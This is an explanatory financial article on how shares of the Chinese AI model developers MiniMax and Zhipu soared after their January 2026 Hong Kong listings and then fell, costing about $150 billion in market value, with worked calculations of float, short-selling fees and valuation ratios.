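# The 2026 fall in MiniMax and Zhipu shares

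## What are MiniMax and Zhipu, and what did investors buy in January 2026?

MiniMax and Zhipu are Chinese companies that develop large language models, AI systems that read and write text and computer code. They listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange one day apart in January 2026, each at a market value of about HK$51 billion ($6.5 billion). Market value is the share price times the number of shares. Zhipu had about 440 million shares, so at its offer price of HK$116.20 it was worth HK$51.2 billion. Both companies' shares then rose to many times their offer prices, but by October the two companies had together lost about $150 billion of market value from their highs.

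In January 2026, Zhipu mostly installed models on the computers of Chinese organisations, while MiniMax mostly sold video and chat apps to consumers, largely outside China. Selling access to a model by the amount of text it processes was the smaller part of both businesses, and it was the part that the 2026 price war hit.

### How a model developer earns money

Training a model costs a lot before it earns any revenue, and every request afterwards adds computing costs. Developers can recover this money in several ways.

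One is to charge by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes. According to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), running its M2.5 model for an hour at 100 tokens a second costs one US dollar, which works out to 360,000 tokens for a dollar. Customers usually buy tokens through an API, the interface that lets their software send requests to the model. For example, a shop's website might use an API to send shoppers' questions to a model and display the answers, and the shop's bill would grow with every question.

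AI developers also sell subscriptions, which give customers a usage allowance for a fixed fee. Zhipu's subscription for programmers, the GLM Coding Plan, had more than 242,000 paying users by the time of its annual results. Organisations that want to keep their data in-house can pay for an on-premises system, which runs the model on their own machines. Consumer apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising.

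Token sales can grow so fast that last year's revenue is soon out of date, so companies often quote annualised recurring revenue (ARR), which is the latest month's recurring revenue multiplied by twelve. Longport put the ARR of Zhipu's API business at about RMB500 million at the end of 2025. That implies about RMB42 million in the final month, compared with RMB190 million for the whole year. KrASIA's *MiniMax's ARR tops USD 150 million* shows a similar gap, with 2025 revenue of $79 million. ARR is a fair measure of current pace, but the company has not yet earned that money, and losing a million in monthly sales lowers ARR by twelve million.

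### Zhipu

Zhipu is a Beijing company founded in June 2019 that came out of Tsinghua University. It develops the GLM series of models. Its legal name at listing was Knowledge Atlas Technology, and The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board* reported a later plan to change the English name to Z.AI. Its backers before the listing included the delivery company Meituan, the payments company Ant Group and the venture investors Qiming and Legend Capital. Linklaters, the law firm that advised Zhipu on the offer, ranked it as China's largest independent developer of general-purpose models by 2024 revenue, and the second largest overall, in a note published by Conventus Law.

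Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports revenue of RMB724.3 million (about $100 million), up 132% from the previous year. On-premises systems, which Mo and Chen call the company's core business in *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom*, brought in 73.7% of revenue. The other 26.3% came from the cloud, where customers use models on computers that Zhipu provides.

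On-premises work is largely project work. Zhipu's contracts were expected to last a year or less, so it had to keep winning new ones. Its customer base was broad, though, with no single customer supplying more than 10% of revenue in 2025. The cloud business was small, but its revenue nearly quadrupled during the year while on-premises revenue doubled. An investor in January could reasonably see Zhipu as a software contractor with a young token business, and the case for a high valuation rested mostly on the token business.

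### MiniMax

Yan Junjie, who is 36, founded MiniMax in Shanghai after more than six years at SenseTime, a Hong Kong-listed AI company where he had been a vice president. Yun Yeyi, the president, also came from SenseTime. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, and miHoYo, the maker of the game *Genshin Impact*, are two of the largest outside shareholders, and both have people on the board. Chen Yingjie is a managing director in Alibaba's investment department, and Liu Wei co-founded miHoYo. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* reported that before the listing Alibaba held 13.7%, miHoYo 6.4% and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, 2.6%. It also reported that private investors had valued MiniMax at more than $4.2 billion in August 2025, so the January buyers paid about 50% more.

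MiniMax's revenue in 2025 was $79.0 million, up 159%. The company earned 67.2% of the total from what it calls AI-native products, which are mainly consumer apps, and 73.0% of the total outside mainland China. In the first nine months of 2025, 35% of revenue came from a companion app in which users chat with invented characters, called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China, and 33% came from Hailuo AI, which generates video. More than half of the companion app's revenue came from advertising.

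MiniMax reported a cumulative 236 million users by the end of 2025. In the first nine months of that year, its apps averaged 27.6 million users a month and had about 1.8 million paying users. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California in September 2025 over Hailuo videos of their film characters. MiniMax estimated that damages could reach about $75 million in the worst case, close to a full year's revenue.

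The other 32.8% of revenue came from the Open Platform, which gives businesses and developers API access to the models, and from other services to companies. This part of the business was growing faster than the apps and depended less on a few buyers than before. The largest customer's share of MiniMax's total revenue fell from 30.9% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2025.

### The terms of the two offers

Zhipu began trading on 8 January (HKEX, *Trading Arrangement Notices*) and MiniMax on 9 January (HKEX).

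| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165, the top of a HK$151–165 range |
| New shares sold at listing | 37.4 million | 29.2 million |
| Money raised at listing | HK$4.35 billion | HK$4.82 billion |
| Cornerstone investors | 11, for over HK$2.98 billion | 14, for about HK$2.72 billion |
| Market value at the offer price | HK$51.2 billion | HK$51.0 billion |

Published figures for the offers vary a little, mostly because both offers grew. Baker McKenzie's *Knowledge Atlas Technology global offering and HK listing* (2026) valued Zhipu at about HK$51 billion, and Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) at HK$51.8 billion. The higher figure matches the share count including the over-allotment option, which is the underwriters' right to buy up to 15% more shares. They used it in full on 4 February, bringing the total raised to HK$5.0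 billion.

MiniMax planned to sell 25.4 million shares and reserved the right to add 3.8 million if demand was strong. Based on the planned 25.4 million, Caixin Global's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026) reported maximum proceeds of HK$4.2 billion and a valuation of HK$50.4 billion. etnet, a Hong Kong market data service, lists 29.2 million offer shares, which matches the total with the extra shares included. At HK$165 each, those 29.2 million shares come to the HK$4.82 billion in the table.

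Demand for MiniMax's shares was strong. KrASIA's *MiniMax IPO oversubscribed 1,209 times* counted HK$253.3 billion of margin orders, which investors place with borrowed money. That was 1,209 times the value of the shares first set aside for the Hong Kong public, which made up only 5% of the offer and were worth about HK$210 million. The figure shows a rush among retail investors with cheap credit, but gives little indication of what large funds thought the company was worth.

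The large funds mostly bought shares as cornerstone investors, who receive a guaranteed allotment in return for agreeing to a lock-up, a set period, usually six months, during which they cannot sell. MiniMax's cornerstone investors included Alibaba, already a shareholder, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* also named the fund managers Aspex, Eastspring, Mirae Asset and E Fund. A fund that bought Zhipu shares at the listing under a six-month lock-up could not sell them until July. Investors who held shares before the listing had lock-ups too, some of which run until January 2027.

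This left both companies with a very small free float, meaning the shares that can be traded on the market. According to Knowledge Atlas Technology, the shares sold in its offer, including the over-allotment, made up 9.65% of all Zhipu shares. At the offer price, the cornerstones' money bought about 25.6 million of the 43 million shares sold. That left roughly 17 million, less than 4% of the company, with investors who were free to sell in the first months. The same calculation for MiniMax, before any over-allotment, also gives about 4%. A fairly small amount of buying or selling could therefore set the share price, which was then used to value the whole company.

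In Hong Kong, a bank may support a newly listed share for about a month by buying it in the market. Zhipu's bank bought 722,600 shares at HK$116.10 to HK$116.20, the last of them on 8 January, the first day of trading. At some point that day, then, the stock traded no higher than the price investors had just paid in the offering. The bank had resold all of the shares by 2 February, at HK$190.70 to HK$262.

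### Why Hong Kong, and why January

Neither company made a profit, but Chapter 18C of the Hong Kong exchange's listing rules admits "specialist technology" companies that cannot meet the ordinary financial tests. Those with annual revenue below HK$250 million can also list, and are classed as pre-commercial. MiniMax listed in this category because its 2024 revenue was $30.5 million, or about HK$238 million. Its revenue passed the threshold in 2025.

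Hong Kong also gave the companies access to foreign money at a time when US rules restricted American investment in Chinese AI. Zhipu did not offer its shares to US persons, citing the US outbound investment rule that took effect in January 2025, so New York would have been an odd place for it to list. MiniMax allowed sales to large American institutions.

A shortage of cash is a common explanation for the timing of both listings, but it fits Zhipu much better than MiniMax. Zhipu held RMB2.26 billion of cash at the end of 2025 and had an adjusted loss of RMB3.18 billion for the year, so at that pace the cash would have lasted between eight and nine months. It also had RMB5.2 billion of unused bank facilities, but its directors counted the listing proceeds among their reasons for expecting the company to get through the next twelve months. MiniMax had $1.05 billion in cash and investments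 and an adjusted loss of $251 million, enough for about four years if spending stayed level.

Both companies had another reason to list. Their earlier investors held shares with redemption rights, which let them ask for their money back in some circumstances. Accounting rules treat such shares as debt. Zhipu carried RMB10.1 billion of these claims at the end of 2025, more than four times its cash. The claims became ordinary equity on the day Zhipu listed, and MiniMax's preferred shares converted in the same way.

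The two companies were probably also racing each other to list, to some extent. MiniMax published its prospectus within about two days of Zhipu's, and neither had much to gain from leaving the other as the only listed Chinese model developer for long.

### Two kinds of company

Zhipu is a mainland Chinese joint-stock company, a form it took in March 2025 to prepare to sell shares to the public. After the over-allotment it had 445.8 million shares. About half were H shares, the kind that can trade in Hong Kong, and the other 224.5 million were unlisted. Figures for Zhipu's market value normally include the unlisted shares at the Hong Kong price, although they couldn't be traded there. The mainland form also suits a second listing on the mainland, and Zhipu has since announced plans to issue shares in Shanghai.

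MiniMax is a Cayman Islands company with two classes of shares. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry more votes, and a company that Yan controls through a trust holds 77% of them. That holding is about a fifth of all MiniMax shares but gives Yan far more than a fifth of the votes, so outside shareholders who dislike how he spends their money can do little except sell.

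## Why did the shares rise so high?

MiniMax shares peaked at HK$1,330 in March, about eight times their offer price, and Zhipu shares at HK$2,980 on 22 June, nearly 26 times theirs. Rising demand for tokens and some well-received models gave investors a reason to buy, but the size of the rise probably had more to do with how few shares were available and how hard it was to bet against them.

### Token demand and new models

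The first surge came in February, when both share prices more than doubled. Vishnoi's *China defies global 'AI scare trade' as investors chase winners* attributes the rise to new models and bullish ratings from banks including Morgan Stanley. Zhipu released GLM-5 on 12 February, and MiniMax launched M2.5 just before the Lunar New Year. By February, customers were using more than six times as many tokens a day on MiniMax's M2 text models as in December, according to Tiger Brokers' *MINIMAX-WP Soars 7.55% in Morning Session on Strong Annual Results*.

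In March the excitement moved to AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps and send the model a new request at each step, so one task can use far more tokens than a chat. An open-source agent called OpenClaw became a craze among developers, and MiniMax already had a cloud assistant built on it. MiniMax's shares rose 24% on 9 March and another 22% on 10 March, when they closed at HK$1,220, as Jiang reported in *MiniMax shares surge as OpenClaw boom fuels AI rally*. The next day they fell 8%, but MiniMax, which had revenue of $26 million in the previous quarter, was still worth more than the search company Baidu. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Firm MiniMax Overtakes Baidu by Market Cap* put MiniMax at HK$352 billion and Baidu at HK$338 billion.

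Zhipu's shares made their biggest jump after US officials briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 within days of the cutoff, as Gordon (2026) recounted in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*. GLM-5.2 ranked second, behind Fable 5, on Code Arena, which compares models' coding work in blind tests. It ranked first among the models that developers everywhere could still use, according to 虎嗅网's *智谱六个月内市值突破万亿港元，同期MiniMax股价腰斩* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

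Zhipu's shares rose from a low of HK$1,061 on 11 June to a high of HK$2,980 on 22 June, six trading days later. They reached the high by 9:45 that morning (曾, 2026, *智谱冲击3000港元大关 大模型第一股跻身万亿港元市值俱乐部 暴涨时刻将迎首轮压力测试*) and closed the day at HK$2,410 (中金在线, 2026, *盘中最高超2400%年内涨幅，智谱万亿市值是如何炼成的？*). With 445.8 million shares, Zhipu was worth HK$1.33 trillion at the high and HK$1.07 trillion at the close, a difference of about HK$250 billion.

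A strong model can justify a higher share price. It is a poor explanation for a company's value nearly tripling in six trading days.

### Two companies and very few shares

The shares rose so high partly because of what analysts call a scarcity premium, the extra price investors pay when they have no substitute. Someone who wants to own shares in a carmaker can choose among dozens, so an expensive one loses buyers to a cheaper one. In early 2026, a fund that wanted a listed Chinese developer of language models could choose only MiniMax or Zhipu. In *From scarcity to execution*, Lee reported that Xiong Wei, an analyst at the bank UBS, cited this shortage and the small number of tradable shares.

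The scarcity premium is hard to measure, but the February rally is consistent with one. MiniMax and Zhipu shares doubled together, although MiniMax mostly sold consumer apps and Zhipu mostly installed software for organisations. Investors seem to have been buying AI model developers as a group. Such a premium lasts only until rivals list their own shares.

The shortage of shares is easier to measure. HSBC estimated in May that investors could freely trade only 5% of MiniMax's shares and 4% of Zhipu's. The Zhipu estimate is consistent with the about 17 million shares that cornerstone investors had left for others. Some reports give 2.67% for Zhipu, but that figure leaves out the over-allotment.

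With a float of that size, new buying can raise the company's market value by much more than the buyers spend. On 12 June, Zhipu's shares stood at HK$1,097, which valued the company at about HK$489 billion. Suppose new buyers arrive with HK$1 billion. At that price, they could buy about 910,000 shares, which is only 0.2% of the company but more than 5% of the shares available to trade. Many holders of those shares bought them because they expect a further rise, so the buyers have to bid higher to persuade them to sell. If the price has to rise by 10%, Zhipu's market value goes up by HK$49 billion, because it is calculated from all 445.8 million shares, including those under lock-up and those that are not listed.

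The 10% is an assumption, and the actual response depends on how eager holders are to sell. The same arithmetic applies to price falls when a few holders want to sell. Even at the June high, the tradable shares were worth only about HK$52 billion, roughly what the entire company had been worth at its offer price.

Small investors did much of the trading, which probably made the swings wider. Institutions that must disclose their holdings owned only about 9.3% of MiniMax, according to GMT Eight's *Narrative Drives Everything As China's AI Newcomers Enter An Era Of Extreme* (2026). In March, the gap between the day's highest and lowest price averaged about 14 percentage points for MiniMax and 13 for Zhipu, compared with 3.6 for Alibaba.

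### Index funds and mainland buyers

On 8 June, both companies joined the Hang Seng Tech Index, which covers 30 technology companies listed in Hong Kong. They replaced the software companies Kingdee and Kingsoft, according to The Standard's *Hang Seng Index constituents to increase by three*. Joining the index brings in buyers because funds that track it have to hold its members whatever the price.

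Joining the Hang Seng Tech Index had a smaller effect than investors had reason to expect in the spring. Morgan Stanley estimated in April that the two companies could eventually make up 5% to 7% of the index, bringing in $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion. Their starting weights were 0.53% for Zhipu and 0.36% for MiniMax, as Wu reported in *Hong Kong's Hang Seng Tech Index welcomes MiniMax, Zhipu in AI milestone*. Scaled to those weights, Morgan Stanley's estimate comes to about $220 million for the two together. MiniMax's shares fell 8.4% on the day it joined, in a broad sell-off, while Zhipu's rose 1.3%. Some investors may have bought earlier in anticipation, but index funds can't have contributed much to MiniMax's March high, which came about three months before it joined.

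Also on 8 June, Zhipu entered Stock Connect, the scheme through which mainland Chinese investors buy Hong Kong shares. This probably mattered more for Zhipu. By 18 June, mainland investors had bought over HK$5 billion more of its shares than they had sold, by 曾's count. That was about a fifth of the value of its tradable shares at the time. Over the same period, Zhipu's market value rose by about HK$350 billion, or roughly HK$70 for every HK$1 of net mainland buying. GLM-5.2 came out in the same period, so the buying cannot explain the whole rise, but such a high ratio would be very surprising if a normal proportion of the company's shares were tradable.

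### Why sceptics stayed out

Normally, investors who think a share is too expensive can push the price down by selling it short. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back more cheaply before returning them to the lender. The lender charges a fee for as long as the loan lasts.

Because so few MiniMax and Zhipu shares were in circulation, short sellers had few to borrow. In mid-May, the annual borrowing fee was about 39% of the shares' value for MiniMax and 27% for Zhipu, compared with 0.25% for an ordinary, heavily traded share. Yu and Vishnoi report these figures from the data provider S3 Partners in *China's hot, unprofitable AI stocks are hard to short until July*.

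A short seller who borrows 1,000 MiniMax shares and sells them at HK$800 each receives HK$800,000. At 39%, a year's fee on that sum is HK$312,000, so the share price must fall by 39%, to HK$488, for the short seller to break even. Someone who correctly judged the shares to be overpriced by a third would still lose money. Lenders usually recalculate the fee as the price moves, however, and if the price fell steadily over the year, the break-even drop would be about 33%. If the fee is instead fixed at the starting price, the break-even drop for Zhipu is 27%. For an ordinary share priced at HK$800, a fall of HK$2 would cover the fee.

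The fee was less of a deterrent over a shorter period. Borrowing MiniMax shares from mid-May until the first lock-ups ended in July would have cost about 6% of their value. The shares fell by more than half between 29 May and 12 June, so anyone who managed to borrow some and timed the trade well made a lot of money.

Timing was the bigger danger for short sellers, especially with Zhipu. Its shares rose from roughly HK$1,100 in mid-May to HK$1,993 on 29 May. They fell back to HK$1,097 on 12 June, then reached HK$2,980 ten days later. Someone who had sold short at HK$1,100 and still held the position at the high would have been down HK$1,880 a share, far more than they had received from the sale. Brokers ask for more collateral as such losses grow, and short sellers who can't provide it have to buy the shares back immediately, which pushes the price up further. This may have added to the June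 jump.

Short positions amounted to less than 4% of each company's total shares, according to S&P Global's data. But only 4% or 5% of the total shares were tradable, so short selling could have been heavy relative to the float. The high borrowing fees also suggest that many sceptics wanted to borrow shares, but the market had enough to lend to only a few of them.

Investors who expected the shares to fall had few other ways to bet on it. Put warrants, which pay off when a share's price falls, were scarce. From late April, banks including JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley issued at least 26 call warrants on each company. These give the holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price, so they pay off when the price rises. Bush Chu, an investment manager at Aberdeen Investments, told Yu and Vishnoi that because of lock-ups, a new share's price is often slow to reflect bearish opinion.

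### How expensive were the shares at their highs?

For companies without profits, investors often use the price-to-sales ratio, which is market value divided by a year's revenue. Here are the ratios at the two highs, using 2025 revenue.

| | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| High | HK$1,330, in March | HK$2,980, on 22 June |
| Shares in issue | about 314 million | 445.8 million |
| Market value | about HK$418 billion ($53 billion) | HK$1.33 trillion ($170 billion) |
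| 2025 revenue | $79 million | RMB724 million ($107 million at June's exchange rate) |
| Price-to-sales ratio | about 680 | about 1,590 |

Zhipu's market value had already passed 1,000 times its sales at its earlier peak on 29 May, as Lee noted. Companies in the Hang Seng Tech Index traded at 1.2 times sales in May. Most of them are mature businesses, so OpenAI is a fairer comparison, and Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Market Value Tops Baidu's After Chinese AI Startup's Stock Surge* (2026) put its value at about 18 times sales in March.

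Both companies had more than doubled their revenue in 2025, so buyers reasonably preferred to value the shares against expected revenue. JPMorgan's analysts wrote in March that demand for MiniMax's API gave them high confidence that its revenue would double in 2026, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax shares surge in Hong Kong as OpenClaw boom drives token usage* (2026). Investors also had Anthropic as an example of what could follow. Its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by early May, largely because of its coding tools, according to 21世纪经济报道's *智谱盘中狂飙超40%，市值破万亿港元，年内已涨超20倍* (2026). Coding was also the greatest strength of Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

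The prices look less absurd against forward revenue, but it would take a lot of growth to make them look normal. If MiniMax's revenue doubled, its ratio at the March high would fall from 680 to 340. GMT Eight cited a Bloomberg Intelligence projection that growth at both companies could exceed 150% a year by 2028. If revenue grew by 150% in each of the three years from 2026 to 2028, it would be almost 16 times as large. MiniMax's March high would then be about 43 times 2028 revenue, and Zhipu's June high about 100 times. Annualised revenue also gives lower ratios, but 虎嗅网 still put Zhipu at about 500 times annualised revenue in June, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic.

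Zhipu's share price also rose much faster than analysts' sales forecasts. By 18 June, the average forecast was nearly three and a half times what it had been at the start of the year, while the shares had risen to more than 16 times their earlier price. Better prospects therefore explain part of the rise, and the rest came from investors paying more than four times as much for each dollar of expected sales.

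### Buying Zhipu and betting against MiniMax

Soon after listing, MiniMax was worth twice as much as Zhipu, according to 虎嗅网's *智谱解禁日大涨13%，MiniMax大跌近18%* (2026). From late March to 18 June, Zhipu's shares rose 170% while MiniMax's fell by about half. By 22 June, Zhipu was worth more than five times as much as MiniMax.

Some investors made money from both moves by buying Zhipu and selling MiniMax short, a pair trade that 张 described in *智谱与MiniMax两级分化！市场出现AI大模型“多空配对交易”*. Pair trades are attractive because the return depends mainly on how one share performs relative to the other. If all Chinese AI shares rise or fall together, the gain on one side roughly offsets the loss on the other. An investor who put HK$1 million on each side in late March would have made about HK$1.7 million on Zhipu and HK$500,000 on MiniMax. Borrowing the MiniMax shares at May's rate would have cost at most about HK$90,000.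 Leonid Mironov, a portfolio manager at Gavekal Capital, called the trade very profitable and said that Zhipu had the better models.

Early buyers liked MiniMax for its video and companion apps, but enthusiasm for video faded after OpenAI closed its video service Sora, and investors turned to coding and agents. At the end of June, 投资界's *智谱万亿，该重估MiniMax了* argued that investors now sorted these companies largely by their models' coding rankings rather than by revenue. Those rankings are a fragile basis for a valuation. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 62.1% and MiniMax's new M3 model scored 59.0%, both ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, yet Zhipu was by then worth over seven times as much as MiniMax.

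Pricing probably hurt MiniMax more than the three-point gap. MiniMax launched M3 on 1 June with new billing rules that cut subscribers' allowances without warning. Its shares opened 7% up that day but closed 15% down. About a week later, MiniMax halved M3's price. Zhipu, by contrast, had raised its API prices and kept its customers. Olivia Xu, an analyst at JPMorgan, downgraded MiniMax and took the low price as a sign that the model was weaker than expected.

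Investors also expected a much larger proportion of MiniMax's shares than of Zhipu's to come out of lock-up in July. HSBC estimated about 65% for MiniMax and 虎嗅网 estimated 46%, compared with about 6% for Zhipu. On either estimate, the release would end most of MiniMax's shortage of tradable shares and make them cheaper to borrow, while much of Zhipu's shortage would remain.

Plans for second listings in Shanghai widened the gap between the two companies. Zhipu, a mainland company, got through the early stages in days. MiniMax, registered in the Cayman Islands, had to be worth at least RMB200 billion or convince regulators that its technology led the world. In June it was worth about RMB150 billion, and each fall in its shares made the valuation requirement, the easier of the two, harder to meet.

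Some analysts doubted that the gap between the two shares would last. Bank of America rated both a buy in June and expected MiniMax to catch up after the July lock-ups expired. Felix Wang of Hedgeye Risk Management was the only analyst tracked by Bloomberg with the equivalent of a sell rating on Zhipu. He thought the two companies faced much the same long-term problems, including cheaper models from their rival DeepSeek and other competitors waiting to list.

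## How far did the shares fall, and what does the $150 billion measure?

On 22 October, Zhipu's shares closed 85% below their June high and MiniMax's closed 88% below their March high, leaving the two companies worth about HK$271 billion ($35 billion) together. Measured from each company's highest closing price, their combined loss was roughly $150 billion. Other reasonable starting points give losses from $127 billion to $188 billion, mainly because Zhipu's value moved by hundreds of billions of Hong Kong dollars within days.

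### The price record

Prices are in Hong Kong dollars and market values in billions of Hong Kong dollars. Both are closing figures unless otherwise noted in the table, and ≈ marks a calculated figure.

| Date (2026) | Zhipu price | MiniMax price | Zhipu value | MiniMax value | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 116.20 | 165 | 51.2 | 51.0 | Listing |
| 8 and 9 January | ≈131 | ≈345 | 57.9 | 106.7 | First day of trading for each |
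| 18 March | – | 1,330 (day's high) | – | ≈418 | MiniMax's all-time high |
| Around 12 April | ≈780 | ≈940 | ≈347 | ≈295 | Between the two highs |
| 29 May | 1,993 (day's high) | 840 | ≈889 | 263.5 | Zhipu's first peak |
| 12 June | 1,097 | 396 | ≈489 | ≈124 | Two-week slide before the July lock-up expiries |
| 22 June, morning | 2,980 (day's high) | – | 1,330 | – | Zhipu's all-time high |
| 22 June, close | 2,410 | 616.50 | ≈1,074 | ≈193 | Same day |
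| 9 July, 2:20 p.m. | over ≈1,700 | 289.60 | over ≈790 | 90.8 | MiniMax's first lock-ups end |
| 17 July | 1,107 | 216 | 515.4 | 75.4 | News from the rival developer Moonshot AI |
| 22 October | 460.80 | 160.70 | ≈215 | 56.6 | MiniMax's first close below its offer price |
| Around 20 November | – | ≈100 | – | ≈35 | MiniMax's founder is no longer a billionaire |
| 4 December, morning | up 20% on the day | up 48% on the day | – | – | Rebound |

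Some entries rest on indirect evidence. The April prices come from Fortune (2026), which reported gains of more than 570% for Zhipu and 470% for MiniMax since listing. The first-day values are from The Executive Brief's *Zhipu overtakes MiniMax in Hong Kong AI debut aftermath*. *MiniMax解禁首日大跌20%，市值跌破千亿港元* (刘, 2026) gave MiniMax's price for 9 July and put Zhipu's value more than HK$700 billion above MiniMax's, which implies a Zhipu share price of at least about HK$1,700.

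A sharp rebound interrupted the fall. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reported drops of 45% for Zhipu and 53% for MiniMax in the two weeks to 12 June. Lee put the combined loss over those weeks at more than HK$400 billion, a cautious figure, since Zhipu's fall from its 29 May high accounts for HK$400 billion alone and MiniMax's adds about HK$140 billion. Five trading days later, Zhipu's closing price had more than doubled and MiniMax's had risen 56%.

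The worst day in the table was 17 July, when Zhipu fell 28% and MiniMax 16%, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). Zhipu's market value dropped by about HK$205 billion that day, almost as much as the company was worth in October.

Between their highs and 17 July, MiniMax and Zhipu together lost about HK$1,155 billion ($147 billion) in market value, or 78% of what they had lost by 22 October. Events after mid-July can therefore explain only about a fifth of the total loss. But those who still held the shares faced further large losses, as Zhipu's price fell another 58% from 17 July to 22 October and MiniMax's fell another 26%.

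### MiniMax falls below its offer price

MiniMax's shares fell 6.5% on 22 October to close at HK$160.70, after touching HK$158.10 during the day. They fell below the January offer price of HK$165 for the first time, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化* (2026). Zhipu fell 7.1% to HK$460.80 the same day. It had traded as low as HK$447 by midday, according to 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026).

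The offer price has no special meaning for a company's finances, but it helps show who has lost money. MiniMax had never traded below its offer price of HK$165 until that day, so everyone who had bought earlier, in the offer or on the market, and still held the shares was now losing money on them. Zhipu's shares were still at almost four times their offer price.

### November and December

Both shares kept falling after 22 October. They dropped sharply later that month when Moonshot presented another model, according to IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026). By 20 November, MiniMax had fallen more than 90% from its high. Коммерсантъ's *Основатель MiniMax потерял $11,6 млрд и перестал быть миллиардером* (2026) reported that Forbes then valued MiniMax founder Yan Junjie's fortune at $959.5 million, down from a peak of $12.6 billion. Morning Sun had put it at about $3.3 billion in July.

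Yan's fortune consists mostly of MiniMax shares, so it gives a rough idea of the share price. The fortune had shrunk to 7.6% of its peak, and 7.6% of the peak share price of HK$1,330 is HK$101. Forbes also put the company's loss of market value at HK$432 billion. Divided among the roughly 352 million shares in issue in October, that is a fall of about HK$1,226 a share, to about HK$104. Both calculations give a price of around HK$100, some 40% below the offer price.

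On the morning of 1 December, Zhipu shares were up 8.5% and MiniMax shares 4%, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念股走强 智谱涨超8%* (2026). The next morning, Zhipu went from a gain of more than 4% to a loss of more than 10%, and MiniMax from a gain of more than 9% to a loss of more than 3%, as 东方财富网's *港股大模型股冲高回落 智谱跌超10%* (2026) reported.

On 3 December, MiniMax closed more than 19% higher and Zhipu more than 3% higher. The Hang Seng Tech Index fell 0.64% that day, according to *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%* (马, 2026), so a rising market cannot explain the gains. Shortly after 10 a.m. on 4 December, MiniMax was up another 48% and Zhipu another 20%, according to *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (每日经济新闻, 2026).

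MiniMax's gains on those two days compound to about 76%. If the shares stood at HK$100 on 2 December, they were at about HK$176 on the morning of 4 December. That would put them back above the offer price but still 87% below the March high, because they had fallen by more than 90% before the rebound.

### Four ways to calculate the loss

The two companies' shares peaked three months apart, and MiniMax had already lost more than half its value when Zhipu peaked. Measuring the combined loss from each company's own high therefore gives a larger figure than measuring from any single day.

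The measured fall also depends on whether the peak is the highest traded price or the highest closing price. This matters a lot for Zhipu, because its market value dropped by HK$250 billion within the day on 22 June. The gap between the two prices is smaller for MiniMax. 凤凰AI研究院's *MiniMax，回吐上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) gives MiniMax's gain at its March high as 650%, which corresponds to about HK$1,240 and is probably based on closing prices.

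The table below gives four calculations of the loss up to the close on 22 October, converted at HK$7.84 to the dollar. MiniMax's value on 22 June is about 314 million shares multiplied by the closing price of HK$616.50 that 虎嗅网 reported.

| Starting point | Combined value at the start | Loss by 22 October |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's highest traded price, in March and June | HK$1,746 billion | HK$1,475 billion ($188 billion) |
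| Zhipu's high on 22 June plus MiniMax's close that day | HK$1,522 billion | HK$1,251 billion ($160 billion) |
| Each company's highest closing price, in March and June | HK$1,463 billion | HK$1,192 billion ($152 billion) |
| Both companies' closing prices on 22 June | HK$1,268 billion | HK$997 billion ($127 billion) |

The third calculation comes closest to $150 billion and fits the description of a loss from the companies' highs. It assumes that Zhipu never closed above the HK$2,410 of 22 June. The second also gives about $150 billion if it ends earlier in October, when the shares were a little over a quarter higher than on 22 October. Either way, $150 billion is a fair round number. The $188 billion figure overstates the pair's combined loss, because their combined value never reached HK$1,746 billion at any one time.

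The size of the loss depends much more on the start date than on the end date. If both shares had been 10% higher on 22 October, the loss would have been only about $3.5 billion smaller. Measured from 12 June, five trading days before Zhipu's high, the loss to 22 October is $44 billion. Most of the $150 billion is therefore value that Zhipu gained in the second half of June and lost again by mid-July.

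The two companies' combined value rose from HK$102 billion at listing, based on the offer prices, to HK$271 billion on 22 October.

### Why market value fell less than the share price

Both companies sold new shares in July, which increased the number of shares used to calculate their market value. Zhipu had about 446 million shares before the sale and about 466 million afterwards. MiniMax had about 314 million in early July and about 352 million by October, an increase of 12%.

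On 22 October, MiniMax's share price was 2.6% below the offer price. *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司* (杨, 2026) gives its market value that day as HK$56.6 billion, 11% more than the HK$51.0 billion at listing. Market value rose while the share price fell because the company had more shares. The share price is therefore a better measure than market value of how a shareholder's investment has done.

Between their highs and 22 October, MiniMax's share price fell 87.9% and its market value 86.4%, while Zhipu's share price fell 84.5% and its market value 83.9%. Market value fell slightly less than price because of new shares, which added about HK$15 billion (roughly $2 billion) to the two companies' combined October value.

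The difference grows when a calculation applies today's number of shares to an old price. Forbes put MiniMax's loss at HK$432 billion, which is more than the company's peak value of about HK$418 billion. Forbes probably multiplied the fall in price by the later number of shares, which would put the March value at about HK$469 billion. This is a reasonable way to show what the price fall means for the company's present shares, but many of those shares did not exist in March. Using this method for both companies would raise their combined loss, measured from their separate highs to 22 October, to about $202 billion.

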